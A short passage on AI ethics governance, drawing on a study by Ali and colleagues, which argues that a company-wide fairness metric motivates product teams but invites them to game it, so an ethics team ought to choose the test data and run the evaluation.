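Shared targets give the product team its own reason to fix a harm. One participant in the study by Ali and colleagues recalled being told that everything would change if the chief executive adopted a single company-wide metric for ethics or fairness. Such a metric would also give product teams a reason to make the number look good, for example by testing on easier photographs. The ethics team should therefore choose the test data and run the test, even when the result affects another team's bonuses.
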